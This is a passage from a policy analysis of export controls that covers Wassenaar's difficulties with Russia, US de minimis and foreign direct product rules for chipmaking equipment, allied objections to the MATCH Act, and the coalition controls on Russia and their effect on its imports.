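The remaining members could try to ignore the consensus rule and carry on without Russia. CSIS warns that this might alienate other members, and that the group could lose several countries instead of one. India, for example, might object to the precedent even if it had no wish to defend Russia's conduct. Precedents are rare, according to CSIS, but one is the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

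CoCom's members agreed to close it, but Russia could also block a decision to close Wassenaar. Western governments could all leave, but Russia would remain in a body whose lists their own laws still use. Any replacement would need an agreed list and enough members to justify the effort.

### The case for keeping it

The regime's defenders point mainly to the reach of its lists. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members. Casey notes that non-members also use the regimes' lists to meet their duties under a 2004 UN Security Council resolution, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, called the lists a "public good" in his *General Debate Statement* (2026) and said the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. He has an obvious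 interest in promoting the lists, but non-members' use of them supports his claim. When members agree on an entry, they influence the law in many countries that had no vote on it.

The lists are also built into members' own laws. CSIS warns that dissolving Wassenaar could weaken the legal basis of controls in countries whose laws refer to the lists. Existing entries would not lapse immediately, since each government has its own legislation, but governments would have no agreed way to update them, and the national versions could drift apart. Exporters would then have to work out whether a machine that is uncontrolled in one allied country needs a licence in another.

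Wassenaar's membership is also unusually varied. It includes India and Turkey, which a smaller group built around American policy towards China might struggle to attract. Some governments can accept a control more easily if it names no target. European officials, for instance, worry that a new coalition openly aimed at China would damage trade and investment. SIPRI adds that controls directed at particular states, or used purely for strategic advantage, may make export controls in general seem less legitimate. It suggests that members reconsider China's old application to join, but admits this would be very hard now.

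SIPRI also points out that proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little traction. This suggests that Wassenaar is hard to replace, though the reason may be the difficulty of founding a new body more than the merits of the old one. SIPRI's point about discussion is more persuasive, because even when Russia blocks an entry, specialists from the other members can compare definitions and later use them in national rules. They could do the same in another forum, but in Wassenaar they already have the contacts and procedures.

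Still, Wassenaar is not a good instrument for keeping AI chips from China. Its members never promised to deny China anything, and Russia, which is a member, has a strong reason to block controls that might also hurt its own military. The defenders' case is much stronger for the thousands of ordinary items on which even rivals may want common rules.

### Has Washington pulled back?

The United States helped found Wassenaar, and its 2018 export control law makes it national policy to take part in multilateral export control bodies. In early 2025, BIS nevertheless began to turn away from them. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's new head, explained his thinking to staff at a closed meeting on 27 March. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025) drew on a recording of the meeting.

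At the meeting, a BIS official said the bureau had recently paused approvals of staff travel to Wassenaar and the other regimes. Kessler replied that he was reviewing whether such trips were a good use of money but had not formally rejected any. He called the multilateral system "less effective and less relevant", singled out Wassenaar, and said he wanted to move resources from it to competition with China. A month earlier, he had told senators that international cooperation was important to effective export controls.

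The reports of a cutback are well founded, but they do not show that the United States has withdrawn. Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025) reported that the senior Democrats on two House committees asked the Commerce Department in May 2025 to state its policy on taking part in export control forums. The lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that BIS had reduced coordination with important allies but had not ended it. The United States was still among the 42 participating states at the December 2025 plenary. It is unclear how many American specialists now attend the technical meetings.

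Kessler, whose main complaint was about time, put the American technological lead over China at roughly 18 to 36 months and refused to spend 12 of them in talks with allies. By that estimate, a Wassenaar addition that took the full three years could use up the whole lead, even if Russia never objected. This is a good reason to seek urgent chip controls elsewhere, but a weaker reason to stay away from Wassenaar. The two House Democrats warned that an American withdrawal from such forums could give other countries an excuse not to adopt similar restrictions. Sending a few engineers to Wassenaar costs little and does not stop the United States from negotiating faster deals with the handful of governments whose companies make the machines.

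## How American rules reach goods made abroad

American export control law covers some products that foreign companies make in their own countries and sell to customers elsewhere, even when other governments have not agreed to the controls. Under the de minimis rule, the controls apply to a foreign product that contains more than a set share of controlled American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, they apply to certain foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment, even if the products contain no American parts. The foreign seller must then check, as an American exporter would, whether the combination of item, destination and buyer requires a licence from BIS.

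### Counting American parts

To apply the de minimis rule, the seller divides the value of the controlled American content by the value of the finished product and compares the result with a threshold. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, American parts generally count as controlled content if they would need a licence or a licence exception to go to the product's final destination. An ordinary American cable in a machine bound for China would usually not count, though it could if the machine were going to certain sanctioned countries.

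Suppose a foreign company sells a chipmaking machine for $50 million, and the machine contains $6 million of controlled American parts, or 12% of the price. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* sets three thresholds, and whether American rules cover this machine depends on which one applies.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Controlled content allowed in a $50 million machine | Do American rules cover the machine at 12%? |
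|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Most destinations, including China | $12.5 million | No |
| 10% | Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria | $5 million | Yes |
| Zero | Certain products, including some chipmaking machines bound for China | None | Yes |

A product exactly at the 25% or 10% limit is exempt, so the company could meet the 10% limit by replacing $1 million of American parts with foreign ones. That would not help under the zero threshold for chipmaking machines, where one American chip of a listed type is enough to make the machine subject to American rules.

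BIS also sets a zero threshold for some lithography machines used to make advanced chips, but waives it if the exporting country has put such machines on its own control list. According to a note in the regulation, Japan did so in July 2023.

An American company cannot use the de minimis rule simply by finishing its machines abroad. Applied Materials argued that its ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in a wafer, were of foreign origin. BIS rejected the argument and imposed a record penalty. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS made clear that assembling an American product abroad does not make it foreign.

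### How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign direct product rule is a set of rules. Each applies only if a product meets two tests, one for how a company made it and another for where it is going or who is buying it.

BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two main ways a product can meet the first test. One is to be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, meaning that its maker used that technology or software directly to produce it. The other is to come from a factory where an essential machine is itself the direct product of such technology or software. That machine can come from any country, and testing equipment counts as essential.

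For the second test, some rules name destinations and others name buyers on the Entity List. Most apply only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the product is going to one of them.

For example, suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses an American etching machine to make chips that contain no American parts and never enter the United States. The foundry needs an American licence to sell the chips to Huawei, but not to sell them to a French carmaker for use in its own cars.

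A company that buys parts from hundreds of suppliers may not know how each part was made. BIS therefore publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can state that its product would come under American rules if sent to a restricted place or buyer. Suppliers don't have to sign one, and BIS does not consider it a complete check.

### From Huawei to almost any chip

The oldest version of the rule covers a foreign product only if BIS already controls that type of product for national security reasons, the product is going to a listed country, and its maker used American technology sensitive enough that BIS requires a written assurance from whoever receives it. Two other long-standing versions cover military and spacecraft items.

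BIS changed the approach in 2020, when it wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters, dates this version to 15 May 2020 and a major expansion to 17 August. Under the Huawei rule, the type of product no longer matters. The rule applies anywhere in the world when Huawei is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, or when the product will go into something that Huawei makes or orders. Even everyday goods can fall under it, such as the hard disk drives in a case that ended in a $300 million settlement.

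BIS then used this model more widely, writing versions for Russia in February 2022. In October 2022 it added one for 28 Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, and others for advanced AI chips and supercomputers. BIS wanted this power over chips like Nvidia's, which an American company designs but TSMC makes in Taiwan. According to CSIS, BIS was also trying to stop Chinese firms from getting controlled equipment and spare parts from American companies through partners in other countries. Hamamoto counted 11 versions of the rule in the regulation as of October 2026.

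The broadest of these rules for chipmaking equipment came in December 2024. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made machines that depended on American technology, and it wrote two rules to stop these purchases. One covers a short list of advanced machines going to China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of machines and parts going to Entity List companies marked with "Footnote 5". BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List at the time, but Hamamoto counts only 16 with this mark, seven of which were already listed.

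Both rules also apply when a machine merely contains a component from a factory that uses American technology. Suppose a South Korean company builds a deposition machine from its own designs, with a small control chip from a Taiwanese foundry. If the foundry made that chip with an American tool, the whole machine meets the product test.

Almost every modern machine has a chip in it, and BIS tells sellers to presume that any chip was made with at least one American tool. CSIS concludes that the rule covers "effectively all chips on earth". BIS calls the presence of a chip a "red flag" that the seller must resolve before going ahead, so a seller could in principle rebut the presumption by showing that its chips came from a factory without American tools. Few sellers are likely to manage this, because American tools are common in chip factories and foreign tools built with American technology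 also count.

### Exemptions as a bargaining tool

The December 2024 rules would have covered most of the world's chipmaking equipment if BIS had not exempted the main foreign suppliers. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 exempt countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan. An unlisted country can still become exempt from the rule on advanced machines by adopting equivalent controls.

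The United States can therefore offer to exempt allies that adopt matching controls. In the earlier example of interchangeable machines, an ally could gain by selling while the others stopped. If the United States can enforce its rule against that ally's companies, they lose the sale whether or not their own government acts. Adopting matching controls will not bring the sale back, but the ally's government will decide on the licences, and its companies will answer to their own officials. The United States gets a control that local customs officers will enforce. BIS had already used this method in its controls on Russia, when it exempted countries that committed to substantially similar controls.

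BIS justified the 33 exemptions partly on the ground that these governments belong to the multilateral regimes and "have the authority to control" the key machines. But a listed country does not automatically lose its exemption if its controls are weaker than the American ones, so Washington's leverage over the Dutch and Japanese governments depends mostly on threatening to take the exemption away. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would write that threat into law, with a deadline.

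BIS also allowed for exempt companies taking over sales that the rule blocks for others. If a company needs a licence to supply a Footnote 5 buyer, but a foreign machine outside the rule does the same job, BIS will generally consider the application case by case. This softens the rule for companies that would otherwise lose sales to an exempt rival, but it also lets more machines through.

The exemptions have gaps that matter to multinational companies. Under the December 2024 rules, a Japanese toolmaker needs no American licence to ship a machine from Japan, but Hamamoto warns that it may need one to ship the same machine from a subsidiary in Southeast Asia. The Huawei rule has no exemption for Japan, so a Japanese factory that sells chips to Huawei may need an American licence even if the chips never leave Japan.

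### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried before to control what European companies sell, and its allies defied it. In 1982 the Reagan administration responded to the crisis in Poland with sanctions meant to stop a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* recounts that Washington ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on the pipeline, with little consultation. European governments sympathised over Poland but were outraged that Washington claimed authority over companies on their soil. They ordered the companies to resume work, and the administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

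As in that dispute, the central question today is whether Washington may decide what a company in Europe sells to a third country, and European governments are again siding with the company. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), an account of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the EU was also considering how to retaliate.

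ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes three differences. The first is that Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese since at least the Biden administration, so the new pressure is not a surprise. This is true, but a government does not have to accept the outcome of talks just because they have gone on for a long time.

ChinaTalk also argues that less is at stake for the allies than in 1982. European leaders then thought the pipeline was vital because it would reduce their dependence on OPEC oil, whereas controls on chipmaking equipment threaten particular companies' profits. Dutch politicians would dispute this. Nicole Maes, a member of parliament, called the bill disastrous for ASML "and therefore also for the Dutch economy".

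ChinaTalk's third difference is that the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted American authority in practice, by letting Washington use the direct product rule to stop the smuggling of banned machines through other countries. This is the weakest of the three, because a government can welcome American help in catching smugglers elsewhere and still refuse to let Washington overrule its own licensing decisions.

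The companies' dependence on American technology probably matters more. ChinaTalk notes that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines all rely on it to some degree, and that the United States could in theory fine companies that broke the rule, seize their assets or cut them off from that technology. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep selling, as European governments ordered their companies to do in 1982, ASML might lose parts it cannot easily replace. But carrying out this threat would also hurt the United States, because American chipmakers need ASML's machines.

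### Objections and replies

Allied governments object mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The article is from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily Online, and supports his view. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls were effective and that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely on an equal footing.

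BIS replies that its authority comes from the American technology used to make the machines. In the December 2024 rule, it argued that because it already restricted these machines when they came from the United States, it should also control them when companies abroad make them with American technology. Foreign companies chose to use that technology and benefit from it. Supporters can also point to the risk of backfilling.

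This reply is persuasive for a machine built from American designs but much weaker for the South Korean machine in the example above, whose only link to the United States is a tool that a Taiwanese foundry used to make one small chip. If that link were enough, Washington could claim authority over nearly any modern product.

The legal objection to these rules concerns both American and international law. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it reads as allowing controls on the products of American technology. International law governs whether other countries must respect that claim, and China rejects it. In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that provide for countermeasures against foreign measures it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. A European toolmaker that followed the American rules could therefore be harmed by China's response.

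Other governments may also copy the direct product rule. CSIS found that no American ally has a meaningful equivalent, but China has given itself the power to apply its own controls to goods outside its territory. China could use that power over minerals much as Washington uses its own over chips, and the United States would then have trouble objecting in principle.

### Are companies designing out American parts?

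Critics also worry that companies will avoid American parts to escape American rules. The strength of this incentive depends on the rule. Under a percentage threshold, swapping a few parts may be enough, as with the $1 million of parts in the example above. Escaping the December 2024 rules is far harder. A company would have to replace every chip in its machine with one from a factory that uses no American technology, and build the machine itself without the American technology, software and equipment that the rules specify.

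There is little evidence that foreign toolmakers are removing American content in response to the controls. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, told BIS that recent export controls were reshaping semiconductor supply. But its members have an interest in narrower rules, and supply can shift for other reasons, such as Chinese subsidies. There appear to be no public figures on how much American content Dutch, Japanese or South Korean toolmakers have removed. CSET's market shares measure whose machines chipmakers buy, so they don't show where the parts come from.

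The best-documented precedent for removing American parts is the "ITAR-free" satellites, and even the best-selling model turned out to contain some. Removing them from a chipmaking machine would probably be even harder. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have also had less reason to try while they can ship from home under an exemption. If the United States withdrew the exemptions, they would have a much stronger reason, but they would lose sales immediately and a redesign could take years.

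## The coalition against Russia and the change in what controls are for

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and its allies aligned their export controls within weeks, without going through Wassenaar. The governments that adopted substantially similar restrictions on Russia and its ally Belarus became known as the Global Export Control Coalition (GECC). They aimed to weaken one country's army and industry, whereas since the 1990s governments had used export controls mainly to stop weapons from spreading. American officials soon applied similar thinking to China.

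### How the coalition formed

Some of the groundwork predated the invasion. In September 2021, the United States and the European Union opened a Trade and Technology Council in Pittsburgh, with a working group on export controls. Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, described the group's work in a speech five weeks into the war (Kendler (2022), in *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Officials were to compare risk assessments and licensing practices and bring their approaches to sensitive technology closer together. Companies told officials that they preferred shared controls to unilateral ones, and that the reach of American rules into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American firms.

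To build the coalition, Kendler and Treasury officials travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin. Her deputy Matt Borman spent the following week in Brussels settling the remaining differences. They negotiated remotely with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The first American measures took effect on the day of the invasion. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) exempted 32 countries from parts of the new rules: the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some had not yet adopted their own controls, and BIS accepted their commitment to do so.

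By 30 March, Kendler counted 33 partners, or 34 countries with the United States. Officials gave slightly different totals that autumn. Axelrod (2022), in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, spoke of 37 other countries, while Graves, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, spoke of 38 partners. Adding the United States to Graves's figure gives the 39 members usually attributed to the GECC. All but a handful of the members were therefore in the coalition on the first day.

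### What the members restricted

The coalition started with items already on the lists of the four multilateral regimes. BIS had been reviewing most applications to send these items to Russia under a presumption of denial, because Russia had used chemical weapons against its own nationals. BIS then adopted a policy of denial, with a few exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian needs, and its partners did the same. This aligned the licensing decisions that Wassenaar leaves to each member, without adding items to the regimes' lists.

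BIS also moved 45 Russian military buyers to its Entity List, which cut them off from nearly everything except food and medicine. Not all of its partners had an equivalent list. Kendler said some used their own lists and others relied on financial sanctions to restrict the trade.

The coalition then controlled goods outside the regimes' lists. The United States had long controlled some less sensitive goods alone, officially for "anti-terrorism" reasons. BIS chose 52 entries from these controls that mattered to Russia's defence and aerospace industries, including parts for civil aircraft, and applied the policy of denial to them. The other coalition members adopted the list too, although they normally control only what the regimes have agreed and Wassenaar had never approved it. The EU calls its version the Advanced Technology List.

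Finally, BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to a whole country for the first time. Its main Russia rule covered most types of foreign-made goods on the Commerce Control List if the maker had used specified American technology, software or equipment and knew that the goods would end up in Russia. A stricter version for listed military buyers also covered everyday EAR99 goods.

Both versions apply even when a product passes through intermediate countries. Suppose a Malaysian factory uses American equipment to make a controlled circuit board and sells it to a Turkish company that it knows will build it into radios for Russia. The factory needs an American licence for the sale to Turkey. BIS expected about 2,000 extra licence applications a year from the main rule and 350 from its new list-based requirement.

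A German factory making the same board would not need an American licence, because Germany was on the exemption list and its own controls covered the sale. Kendler said BIS designed the exemption partly to answer companies' complaints about the reach of American rules into Europe. BIS could also grant a partial exemption, leaving the American rule in place for goods the partner did not control itself.

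Members coordinated much less on goods outside this core. The United States and the EU also restricted various industrial and luxury goods, but BIS did not back these restrictions with the product rule. Casey cites a September 2022 study by Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, who found that the EU, the United States or both had sanctioned more than 35% of all product categories. Of those categories, both had sanctioned only about half, the EU alone 31%, and the United States alone 19%. BIS widened its lists in February 2023 to match its partners' more closely.

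This contrast suggests that the threat of the product rule, with an exemption for countries that joined, helped produce alignment. But the core items also had clearer military uses, so governments would probably have agreed on them more easily anyway.

### A shared list for customs officers

Russia turned to dealers in third countries to get around the controls. Customs officers there do not use American classification numbers, and many exporters of simple parts have never had to learn them. The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom therefore drew up a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The list identifies these goods by the six-digit Harmonized System codes that customs services use worldwide.

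The EU's version was public by June 2023, when Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board shared it with companies in *Addressing the circumvention of EU export restrictions against Russia* (2023). BIS published 38 codes in July, in four tiers ranked by how critical the goods are to Russian weapons. The top two tiers contained nine codes. In September, BIS added seven codes, covering goods such as navigation antennae and bearings for heavy vehicles, and divided the third tier into mechanical and non-mechanical items, according to its *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia’s Illegal Invasion* (2023). The partners added some computer-controlled machine tools in February 2024.

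Exporters are meant to use the list as a warning. If a new trading company in Central Asia orders bearings under a listed code, the seller should find out who will use them before shipping. The codes are easy to apply but broad, so many shipments under them will be harmless. The ranking helps companies and customs services decide which shipments to examine first.

Governments also issued joint advice to companies and shared information about evasion. In May 2023, BIS and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit issued a joint alert on evasion alongside new American measures coordinated with the G7 summit in Japan, according to Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Sanctions and Export Controls Against Russia and FinCEN Alert* (2023). Officials from the four governments behind the list met in Washington in September 2023 and in Tokyo in February 2024. BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024) describes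 a separate G7 group in which enforcement officials exchanged information and methods. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also began coordinating export enforcement in 2023.

Much of this work led to action against companies outside Russia. By September 2023, BIS had added to the Entity List more than 60 parties in over 20 countries other than Russia and Belarus for reasons connected with the war. By February 2024, it had listed over 200 companies in third countries for diverting goods to Russia. The increase could mean that evasion was growing, that BIS was getting better at finding it, or both.

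### Why it happened so fast

The invasion gave the members a common threat. Kendler described their response as "shared horror with common purpose". Weinstein (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, recounts that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Congress he did not think the United States could have won the same support before the invasion. Estevez also doubted that acting alone would have deterred Russia nearly as much.

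The United States had little trade to lose, since it supplied only about 5% of Russia's imports. The coalition as a whole supplied roughly 50%, so the other members accounted for about nine tenths of the trade at stake. By September 2023, the coalition's exports to Russia had fallen by $81.1 billion. Low American costs explain why the United States found it easy to lead, but the shared threat better explains why others followed at much greater expense. Martin's earlier finding that costly sanctions attract cooperation explains little here, because the leader's own trade losses were small.

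European governments also had a faster legal route than usual. The EU's ordinary dual-use controls largely follow the regimes' lists, and Weinstein cites a 2020 study which found that the EU had no power to add items itself. Under sanctions law, however, the EU could restrict a named country's access to goods that no regime controlled, and Russia had no vote on the decision. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) explains that the EU's foreign policy chief and the Commission prepare a proposal, which the Council of member governments must adopt unanimously. Each country's customs service then enforces the sanctions.

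The Council had adopted 21 packages of sanctions by August 2026, but it usually has to renew the measures every six to twelve months. Russia could not block these sanctions as it could block controls in Wassenaar, but any of the 27 EU governments could.

### Does the coalition still function?

The coalition's members still have their controls in force, but they enforce them together much less than in 2024. Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) confirms that in December 2025 the United States still required licences to export luxury goods and anything on the Commerce Control List to Russia.

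American participation in joint enforcement fell sharply in early 2025. In March, European officials said the United States had scaled back its role in the working groups the allies set up in 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Europe Says U.S. Scaled Back Russian Sanctions Evasion Enforcement* (2025). It was unclear whether this was deliberate or due to a shortage of staff. In May, the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, told foreign ministers that the United States and the EU had completely stopped working together against sanctions evasion, and that the G7's efforts had "lost momentum". Meduza's *E.U.–U.S. talks on tackling Russia sanctions evasion fail* (2025) took his remarks from a German newspaper's report on an internal Foreign Ministry document.

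*Dropping the Baton* (2025), by Democratic staff on two Senate committees, counts the sets of new sanctions and export controls that the Treasury, State and Commerce departments announced over the war. The departments announced at least 16 in every six-month period from February 2022 until President Trump's second term, and none in the first six months of that term. The staff were political opponents of the administration, but anyone can check their count against the public announcements. The count leaves out fines and arrests, so some enforcement may have continued.

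Officials explained the pause by saying new measures would close off talks with Moscow. The Senate staff replied that the administration had announced 21 sets of sanctions on Iran while holding or considering talks with Tehran. Iran replaced Russia as the main target of new American sanctions listings for 2025 as a whole, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026).

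European governments have kept adding measures. Covington's *EU Adopts Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2026) describes new EU asset freezes on companies in Kazakhstan, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere that had supplied Russia with restricted goods. The United Kingdom introduced new end-use controls at about the same time. On 25 November 2026, the EU tightened restrictions on dual-use and advanced technology exports to 15 more Russian entities (Council of the EU, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). It also removed one entity from the list after receiving "credible assurances" that the entity would not trade sensitive goods with Russia (quoted in The Brussels Times, *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026).

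The EU still ties some of its sanctions decisions to the G7. In April 2026 it made a planned ban on shipping services for Russian oil conditional on G7 agreement, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Washington, meanwhile, eased some of its own pressure on Russia in October by authorising imports of Russian diesel, as Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reported. That decision makes a common G7 policy on Russian fuel seem less likely, though it did not change any export control.

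Europe is also divided, as Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026) reported in July. The EU's auditors found that member states enforce the trade sanctions differently, which lets companies send goods through the more lenient states.

Governments have to keep updating export controls on a country at war, because its suppliers set up new companies as soon as the old ones are listed. Similar national rules are therefore a poor substitute for joint enforcement, especially when much of the supply comes from outside the coalition. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) identifies China as now the main source of the inputs that Russia's defence industry can no longer get from the West.

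### From stopping weapons to weakening a country

Before 2022, most export controls depended on a link between an item and a weapon. Kevin Wolf, the former assistant secretary of commerce, told ChinaTalk (Schneider and Zhang (2022), in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*) that officials asked, for example, whether a chip was hardened against radiation or whether a device worked at a frequency that military radar uses. The regimes' lists consist largely of such items and do not single out a country. The laws of America's allies follow the same pattern.

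Governments designed the Russia controls by starting with the country and then identifying what its army and economy needed. BIS said it wanted to "impair the country's key industrial sectors". The EU's trade sanctions aim to degrade Russia's industrial capacity over the medium term, according to the European Court of Auditors. Under this approach, an ordinary aircraft part with no special military feature can be a target because Russia needs it and cannot easily make it. The American ban on luxury goods went further and was meant to raise costs for Russians and Belarusians who supported the government and the war.

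This was partly a return to an older practice. CoCom had targeted the Soviet bloc, and Wolf notes that Cold War controls were more strategic than those that followed. In 2018, Congress had also told the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that did not fit the traditional categories. But in Wolf's view, neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration clearly explained what national security meant outside those categories until Jake Sullivan gave a speech in September 2022.

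### Sullivan's speech

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered on 16 September, Sullivan announced two changes in how the Biden administration thought about export controls.

The first concerned how far ahead the United States should stay. It had followed what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For example, if American companies were selling their fifth generation of a chip at home, they might sell the third abroad, and could sell the fourth once the sixth arrived, so foreign buyers kept advancing but stayed behind. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". If officials stop raising the limit on what can be exported, each new American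 generation widens the gap unless the other country advances on its own.

He based his second change on the allied controls against Russia. He said they had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and that this showed controls could be "more than just a preventative tool". He said robust, durable and comprehensive controls could be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and eventually weakening their forces on the battlefield.

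These two ideas need different evidence. The Russia case could support the second, although Sullivan was speaking less than seven months into the war, and the dishwasher story was a weak basis for a general doctrine. It provides little evidence about the first, because Russia depended on imported chips, whereas China was building its own chip industry and could respond to a fixed limit by investing more in it. Russia's troubles could not show whether the United States could maintain a widening lead over such a country.

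### What Washington drew from it for China

BIS issued its new chip rules for China three weeks after the speech. That November, Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's head of enforcement, presented the controls on China and Russia as part of one strategy. He cited Sullivan on the connection between American technological advantages and national security, and said the administration's two priorities were out-competing China and constraining Russia.

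Wolf thought the new approach was a direct response to China's use of commercial technology to modernise its military. The October rules covered items several steps removed from any weapon. Modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special machines and people to service them. Wolf accepted that most uses of these items were commercial, but he saw no sign in the rules of a purely economic aim and did not consider them a broad attempt to separate the two economies.

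This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because a government can link almost any advanced industry to some military use in enough steps. Allies may disagree about where to stop. The older test was narrower, but it gave governments with different China policies something technical to agree on.

Other analysts doubted that the Russia coalition was a model for controls on China. In CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, published days after Sullivan's speech, William Reinsch asked whether the common approach to Russia would be "a one-off event or the beginning of a trend". He wrote that the Russia measures responded to a crisis, while dealing with China required a longer and more carefully constructed strategy that allies might not accept. He also criticised Sullivan for ignoring the cost to American technology companies.

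Weinstein, then a researcher at CSET, had given a similar warning to a congressional commission in August. She took some encouragement from the controls on Russia, because controls work better when they have a clear purpose and allies join in, and she wanted to turn the coalition into a permanent regime. But she called its success "unique to this scenario" and thought a similar response to China unlikely unless China invaded Taiwan. China is more self-sufficient than Russia and central to many supply chains. Her goal for export controls was also more modest than Sullivan's. She described them as a way to delay a competitor and said the United States could not expect them to cripple China's technology sector.

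The doubters have the stronger case on coalition-building. Most of the conditions that let the coalition against Russia form quickly are missing for China, because allies disagree about the threat and have a lot of trade to lose. The EU could in principle use sanctions law again, but all 27 governments would have to agree to target China.

Timing is another difficulty. Governments united against Russia only after it had invaded Ukraine, too late for their controls to deter the invasion but in time to make it harder for Russia to replace lost equipment. Controls meant to keep China from building advanced chips have to work before any crisis, when allies have the least reason to bear the cost.

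Treating controls as a strategic asset also makes it easier to use them for other purposes. Miller & Chevalier observe that in 2025 and the first half of 2026, the United States increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security. Washington can then offer to lift a control in return for something, as it reportedly did with design software and Nvidia's H20 chips.

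## What the controls on Russia achieved

The coalition's controls made it harder and more expensive for Russia to buy chips, bearings and other parts, but Russia has kept building weapons that contain them. Researchers disagree about how far imports fell, partly because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022.

Most studies now use mirror statistics, which add up what other countries report selling to Russia. The reporting countries supply about 97–98% of Russia's total imports. But the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, and governments under pressure to cut this trade have a reason to hide it. Some researchers have also obtained Russian customs records of individual shipments, which are more detailed but incomplete after 2023. Ukrainian investigators also take apart captured and destroyed weapons, which proves that particular parts reached Russia but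 doesn't show how many.

### How far imports fell

The Kyiv School of Economics tracks Russia's imports under the 50 customs codes on the coalition's Common High Priority List. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) used mirror statistics to find that these imports fell to well under half their earlier average right after the invasion. Chinese sales began to make up some of the loss in late 2022, but total imports never returned to their pre-war level.

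The results varied by product. In 2021, Russia bought about $20 million a month of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands, and $63 million in December, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong then became the largest supplier, but its sales have not replaced even the Dutch ones. Russia had much less trouble getting bearings and optical parts, which it bought from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Its imports of computer-controlled machine tools grew.

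*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records up to December 2023 and its own list of the products 35 governments had banned. It compares banned trade with trade that remained legal, before and after the invasion, and adjusts for changes affecting a whole product or supplier country. Imports of banned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55% relative to legal trade. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Across all suppliers, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, so new routes and suppliers replaced about half of the lost imports.

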